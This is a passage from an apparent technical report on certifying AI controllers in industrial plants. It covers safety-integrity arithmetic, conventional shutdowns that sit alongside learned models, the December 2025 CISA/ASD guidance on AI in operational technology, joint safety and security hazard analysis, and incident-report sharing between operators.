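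But the standards haven't stopped operators from using AI on dangerous equipment. Plants at Fadhili and Yokkaichi run learned controllers but have kept their conventional interlocks. *AI at work* (2021) found the same preference for conventional protection in an ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI, which refers developers to classic safety functions such as light barriers. Klüver and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a simple non-AI monitor takes on the safety requirements of the AI it watches.

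A company can use AI to improve protection without relying on it. Suppose the reactor keeps its pressure rule, and the learned runaway detector can also trigger the shutdown, which closes the feed valve, but can never keep the valve open. If the pressure rule alone would miss 2 runaways in 1,000, and the detector catches half of those, the system misses 1 in 1,000. The company still claims a miss rate of 2 in 1,000, so it needs no SIL for the detector. But it must show that the detector can't interfere with the pressure rule, and that false alarms won't cause too many shutdowns, since restarting a reactor has its own risks.

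Standards therefore block useful AI mainly where a company wants credit for the AI's own reliability. Controllers are a partial exception. ISO/IEC's grid has no accepted methods for a class III controller that affects the demand rate, but companies can install one because the report is guidance and the safety claim rests on the conventional shutdown. They still need evidence for the demand rate they assume, and the grid includes no method for getting it for a large neural network.

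The balance may shift as technology companies become more involved in writing standards. ISA (2024) reported that Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA led the work on IEC 61508, and that NVIDIA also led ISO/IEC TR 5469, after a period when consultants were in charge. These companies know the technology well, but they sell products that would benefit from wider acceptance of AI, so assessors should look closely at whether the methods for class II reduce risk.

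### Where no accepted route exists

The clearest gap is for class III models used inside a safety function. IEC's draft doesn't cover them, and neither usage level A1 nor A2 offers a method for them. Self-driving cars use large networks for safety-related perception, and ISO/PAS 8800 lets their makers argue case by case that the networks are safe. An assessor can judge those arguments, but they don't provide an agreed way to show that a network meets SIL 3 or SIL 4.

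Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned model's errors statistically, as random failures, and giving them a share of the safety function's failure allowance. Engineers usually treat software faults as systematic, meaning that the same conditions always produce the same failure, and control them through careful development. Under the proposal, the company would also have to disclose the model to the assessor, who would check whether it suits the problem and whether the training data represent real conditions.

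For example, the unattended reactor's shutdown is allowed to fail at most 2 times in 1,000. If the company replaces the pressure rule with the learned detector and gives the detector half of that allowance, the detector may miss at most 1 runaway in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to test it on about 3,000 representative runaways without a miss. With the operator still in place, the shutdown needs only SIL 1, and 300 runaways would be enough. A company might produce 300 in a laboratory for a simple reaction, but it would still have to show that they resemble runaways in the full-size vessel.

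At SIL 4, the operating record needed as proof is too long to be practical. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for a continuous function at 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. A thousand identical machines would need 34 years to accumulate that record, and the model could not change during that time.

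## How companies and public bodies can make safety and security the centre of design

Few companies own the thousand identical machines needed to collect the operating record that a strict safety claim requires. A single company also sees too few failures to learn much from them. Suppose a fault in learned controllers appears on average once in 200 reactor-years. A company with five reactors has about a 12 percent chance of seeing it within five years, but forty such companies that shared their reports would see it about once a year.

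Different companies also know different things about the same controller. The supplier may know that the training data include no cooling failures, and the operator may know that the cooling pump failed twice last winter. They can recognise the danger only if they share this information.

Plants that buy the same component share its weaknesses. The foreword to IET's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) points out that the TRITON malware targeted a safety controller used in many installations worldwide, so the attack on one plant was a warning to the others. IET wants protection to start with the concept of the whole system, and considers it a misconception that engineers can simply add cyber security as a protective shell around an existing one. The reactor's designers can easily leave out a network connection to the shutdown at the drawing stage, but removing one after ten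 years means replacing everything that has come to depend on it.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, joined them. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. The guidance has four principles:

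- understand the risks of AI, and train staff so that they can still run the plant without it;
- consider whether the plant needs AI, or whether established technology would do;
- set up governance and testing;
- build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the AI and the systems around it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC are firmest about large language models. They write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies note that companies typically use language models in business systems, and smaller predictive models closer to the process. The statement clearly covers a chatbot that decides whether to restart the reactor after a shutdown. Its meaning is less clear for the reactor's learned controller, which works with numbers and leaves safety decisions to the shutdown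 system.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in, so an intruder who takes over the AI has no open route to the valves. This works well for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, but not for a live controller, which has to send commands to the plant. The safest place for a live controller is probably inside the plant's own network. The agencies advise operators to ask whether a vendor's product can run on site without constant internet access. They also want companies to limit how much AI actively controls the plant without a human in the loop.

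Companies should decide in advance when the plant will return to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a set standard. The heating network in Darmstadt had such a rule for its buffer tank. The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in. Such a trigger seems much better than asking an operator to watch constantly, because people are poor at monitoring reliable automation.

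Operators also need to know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. If real events happen once every ten years on average, a runaway detector that catches all of them but raises a false alarm once a month will give operators 120 false alarms for each real one. They will probably stop trusting it long before a real event happens.

The guidance is most specific about vendors. Operators should ask them to:

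- explain what AI a product contains, and where its models run;
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components;
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- accept limits on using plant data for training;
- let the operator switch AI features off.

The request for reports about bad advice goes further than ordinary security practice, in which vendors disclose vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. A model can give dangerous advice without any attacker, and the reports would let other customers learn of one customer's bad experience.

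All of this is voluntary, and the guidance sets no failure rates. The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly aligned with ordinary business computing, and they list the lack of AI standards for OT as a problem for operators. Their own example shows how easily safety can be overlooked. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. But a missed failure could injure someone standing next to the generator. The company does require reliable detection, but it measures success by downtime, maintenance costs and equipment effectiveness.

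### One shutdown, two kinds of cause

Safety engineers often find hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen if, say, the flow were too high or too low. IET notes that safety engineers have often had explicit instructions to leave out malicious action, and suggests inviting a cyber security engineer to the HAZOP. According to BSI, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 would require the hazard and risk analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. The draft leaves security measures to other documents, chiefly IEC 62443.

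IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) explains that the series defines security levels by the kind of attack a system should withstand, from incidental manipulation to attacks by highly skilled groups with extensive resources. Although these levels look like safety integrity levels (SILs), engineers can't multiply the two or convert one into the other, because a level such as SIL 2 limits how often a function may fail, while a security level describes an attacker.

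IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) explains how to apply IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It places the safety and security risk assessments within a higher-level assessment that also analyses trade-offs. About five of its 30 pages deal with terms that have more than one definition, which suggests how differently the safety and security professions had been using them.

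The team would first list the ways the reactor's shutdown function could go wrong, then ask how each could happen by accident and how someone could cause it deliberately.

| What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Measure that helps with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pressure reading is too low | A blocked sensor | A falsified signal | A second sensor of another type, wired directly to the shutdown |
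| The trip point is too high | A typing error | An unauthorised change | A physical key that must be turned before anyone can change it |
| The valve stays open | A sticking valve | A bypass that someone has left on | Regular valve tests and an alarm for any bypass |
| The shutdown acts needlessly | A faulty sensor | Repeated false trips, so that staff lose patience and bypass it | A rule that a bypass needs a second person's approval |

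The last row is easy to miss in an ordinary safety study, because a needless shutdown normally counts as safe. The team also has to check whether several measures depend on the same network. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) examines the control of a dam's spillway gate. If the intrusion detector, the check on incoming commands and the operator's alarm display share a network, one compromise of that network can degrade all three.

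### When safety and security conflict

After listing safety and security measures, the team looks for any that conflict. Suppose the control system locks an account for 15 minutes after several wrong passwords, but the pressure can reach its limit in four minutes. An operator who repeatedly mistypes the password during an emergency would be locked out and unable to stop the feed in time. The usual solution is a hard-wired stop button that needs no login. An intruder in the control room could also press it, but at this reactor that would cost money without killing anyone. The team might choose differently for a power grid, where a shutdown is itself harmful.

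Encryption keeps intruders from altering a command, but the IET points out that it can also delay communication and adds another function that can fail. The design team can measure the delay and compare it with the response time required for a shutdown.

Software patches are harder. IET describes a culture conflict between security staff, who want to fix a flaw immediately, and safety staff, who want to fix it after careful consideration. A patch changes the software that the assessor approved, so the company has to repeat at least some of the tests. Suppose this takes a month, and the flaw gives intruders a 1 percent chance a year of taking over both the controller and the shutdown. Only the relief valve would then protect the vessel, so the expected number of ruptures from waiting is

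0.01 ÷ 12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000008.

Now suppose the company installs the patch at once, and there is a 1 percent chance that it disables the shutdown without anyone noticing until the next annual test. With 0.1 demands a year, the expected number of ruptures is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Waiting and patching are almost equally dangerous. But if someone publishes a tool that exploits the flaw, and the chance of an intrusion rises to 20 percent a year, waiting becomes about 17 times as dangerous as patching. IET warns that attacks that once needed a state's resources can quickly come within reach of unskilled people. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has shortened the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Always waiting for a full retest is therefore getting riskier. A company can avoid much of this dilemma by designing the shutdown system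 so that staff can disconnect it from the network for a month and still run the plant.

Some conflicts between safety and security have no perfect solution. IET gives the example of cockpit doors, which airlines strengthened after the hijackings of September 2001. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain and flew the aircraft into the ground. Airlines then had to keep two crew members on the flight deck at all times, although pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft before with a second person present. A safety measure can also create a security problem, as in *Safety Graph* (2026), where safety checks connect a previously offline workstation to the network.

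*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that automatically compares safety and security constraints in pairs and detects conflicts. The method can't determine how much delay is acceptable in return for a given level of protection.

### Attacks in the risk calculation

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds attacks to the layer of protection analysis used for the reactor in this report. Its example is a simulated chemical reactor with real industrial controllers, in a laboratory at Qatar University. The hazard is an overflow that could kill two or more people, and the target is one such event in a million years. If engineers ignore attacks on the equipment, they calculate that the shutdown can fail at most 1 time in 113 and still meet the target.

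The calculation changes if an intruder can disable the shutdown, either directly or through its data link with the ordinary controller. Tantawy and colleagues choose a design in which a direct attack has a 0.003 probability of success and an attack through an already compromised controller has a 0.0426 probability. By their formula, direct attacks account for about 45 percent of the tolerable rate and attacks through the controller for another 32 percent. That leaves 23 percent for ordinary failures, so the shutdown may now fail at most 1 time in 500.

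Both requirements fall in the SIL 2 band. If a company ordered "a SIL 2 shutdown" and received one that fails 1 time in 200, the shutdown would qualify as SIL 2 but fail more often than the target allows.

Better hardware can compensate for weak security only up to a point. If direct attacks succeeded with a probability above about 0.0067, they alone would exceed the tolerable rate, and no shutdown could meet the target, however reliable it was. Changing the architecture can help more. With a link that carries data out of the shutdown but not into it, the same formula gives a requirement of about 1 in 210 instead of 1 in 500.

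Engineers also have to repeat the calculation as the design develops. In the example, they produce a shutdown that fails 1 time in 600, which looks good enough. A security review then finds that direct attacks are more likely than the engineers had assumed. This tightens the requirement to 1 failure in 643, so they have to improve the design again.

The attack probabilities are the method's weak point. Tantawy and colleagues based theirs on penetration tests and a vulnerability database, and acknowledge that there is no agreed data on attacks as there is for hardware failures. Near the limit, changing the probability of a direct attack by 0.001 can change the requirement by about 80 percent. I would trust the method to compare two designs, such as one with a two-way link and one without, but not to prove that either meets a target of one in a million years.

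### Who makes the decision

IET says the board should be accountable for both safety and security, and should set out how staff resolve conflicts between the two and when they must escalate them. In many organisations, the safety and security teams report to different directors, and their reporting lines meet only at a level where nobody has the technical knowledge to judge between them. IET suggests it may be better to make the operations director responsible for the cyber security of plant equipment, since an IT director may not see it as part of the job.

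Safety and security specialists can work together without merging into one team. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) describes a range of arrangements, from groups that hardly communicate to fully joint engineering. Between these extremes, *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) proposes that each discipline do its own work and exchange results at agreed synchronisation points. This seems the most realistic choice for most companies, because IET finds that few individuals have both sets of skills. For the reactor, the two teams could meet after the hazard study, before anyone fixes the network layout, before start-up and before each software change.

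An outside authority can make sure these meetings happen. At British sites with major chemical hazards, HSE treats the cyber security of control systems as part of plant safety, and has published guidance on it for inspectors since 2017. A plant with an excellent shutdown system but an open network can therefore expect questions from HSE.

### What collaboration has achieved

Aviation has the best-known system for sharing incident reports. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and published their accounts with the names removed. NASA runs the system rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise pilots but generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety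 Team to study accident data and agree on remedies. The team aimed to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80 percent in ten years, and the FAA later put the reduction at 83 percent.

That result is measured in lives rather than documents. However, aircraft, training and warning equipment also improved over the same period, partly through the team's own work, and there is no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the 83 percent came from sharing information.

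Near-miss reporting also needs some changes for autonomous plants, because it relies on someone, such as a pilot, noticing the event. At an unattended reactor, a controller could come close to losing the batch and recover before anyone looked. Companies would therefore have to base their reports on automatic records of every time the shutdown or a guard acted.

Annual verification competitions test tools on a pooled set of problems. The tools have become much faster, and the common scoring has exposed some that give wrong answers, but nobody has shown that this prevents accidents. Plant operators could pool test cases in the same way. If forty companies each contributed five cooling or feed failures, a supplier could test a new controller on 200 failures. The organisers would need to keep some of these secret from developers.

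Joint committees have mostly produced documents, including IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069. These gave safety and security engineers shared terms, without which they could hardly have worked together. But publishing a standard doesn't show that plants became harder to attack. Showing that would take something like repeated break-in tests at plants before and after they adopt the standard.

According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the £12 million programme ran from 2018 to 2023, funded 26 demonstration projects, trained more than 1,000 people and published 169 peer-reviewed papers. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which paid for it jointly with the university, adds that new standards refer to the programme's guidance. They now support a £10 million successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

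These figures measure activity, and they come from the people who ran or funded the work. The SMIRK team's use of York's AMLAS method to build its safety case is better evidence of the programme's influence, although it doesn't show that the method makes systems safer.

Unlike universities, groups led by plant operators can influence what suppliers sell. IET observes that one company may be too small a customer to impose security conditions on a supplier. If fifty companies put the same conditions in their contracts, the supplier has a reason to change its product. NAMUR, one of the two associations behind the autonomy scale for process plants, has developed an architecture that sends plant data to monitoring software through a separate channel, without disturbing the core control system. ExxonMobil helped start the Open Process Automation Forum in 2016 so that operators could combine control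 equipment from different suppliers. This may make it easier to replace an unsafe component, although each extra supplier adds connections to secure.

### Obstacles to sharing

Trade secrets are an obstacle, since temperatures and flow rates can reveal a recipe. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model trained on such data may retain some of it for a long time. But other companies seldom need the recipe to learn from a failure. A report that "the controller kept increasing the feed after the cooling-flow sensor froze" is enough for them to run the same test. Security flaws need more care because a detailed public report also helps attackers. The supplier should first warn the component's users privately, then publish once they have had time to protect themselves.

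Fear of lawsuits may be harder to overcome. SMIRK's industrial partners were reluctant to be named in connection with a braking system that existed only in a simulator, and a company that has had a real near miss has much more to lose. Lawmakers could bar courts from using voluntary reports as evidence, while keeping the underlying logs available to anyone who was hurt. The protection should cover only reports that go beyond what the law already requires. Otherwise, a company in Cruise's position could seek protection for an incomplete mandatory report by presenting it as a contribution to learning.

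Competition law restricts what rivals tell each other about prices, output and plans. Discussing a stuck valve is unlikely to break it, but competitors can learn about a plant's output from a report that it stopped for three weeks in May. An independent body can collect incident reports, remove names and dates, and publish them after a delay. Urgent warnings can't wait, so companies should send them separately and leave out production figures.

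Suppliers belong in this work because they know the technology, but they also gain from certain answers. The December 2025 guidance thanks six companies, five of which (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) sell security products. The sixth is the oil company BP. A Nozomi executive told Automation World that the best way to counter AI-based attacks on safety systems is to use AI. He may be right, but a plant that can disconnect its shutdown system from the network has a cheaper option, and nobody earns much from recommending it. The guidance does tell operators to consider established technology first, so the contributors evidently did not use it to promote their products. Committees can reduce the risk of bias by reserving seats for operators and regulators, and by requesting independent test results before they accept a method.

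Agreement also takes time. In 2020, IET found that standards were not yet mature enough to explain in detail how safety and security teams should interact, and five years later the agencies found that AI standards still covered OT poorly. Some delay is reasonable, because a bad standard can spread the same mistake to every plant that follows it. But companies can agree on what to record when a shutdown system acts before they agree on how to certify a neural network. A common record of the time, the pressure, the software version and the controller's last commands would be enough to start comparing plants.
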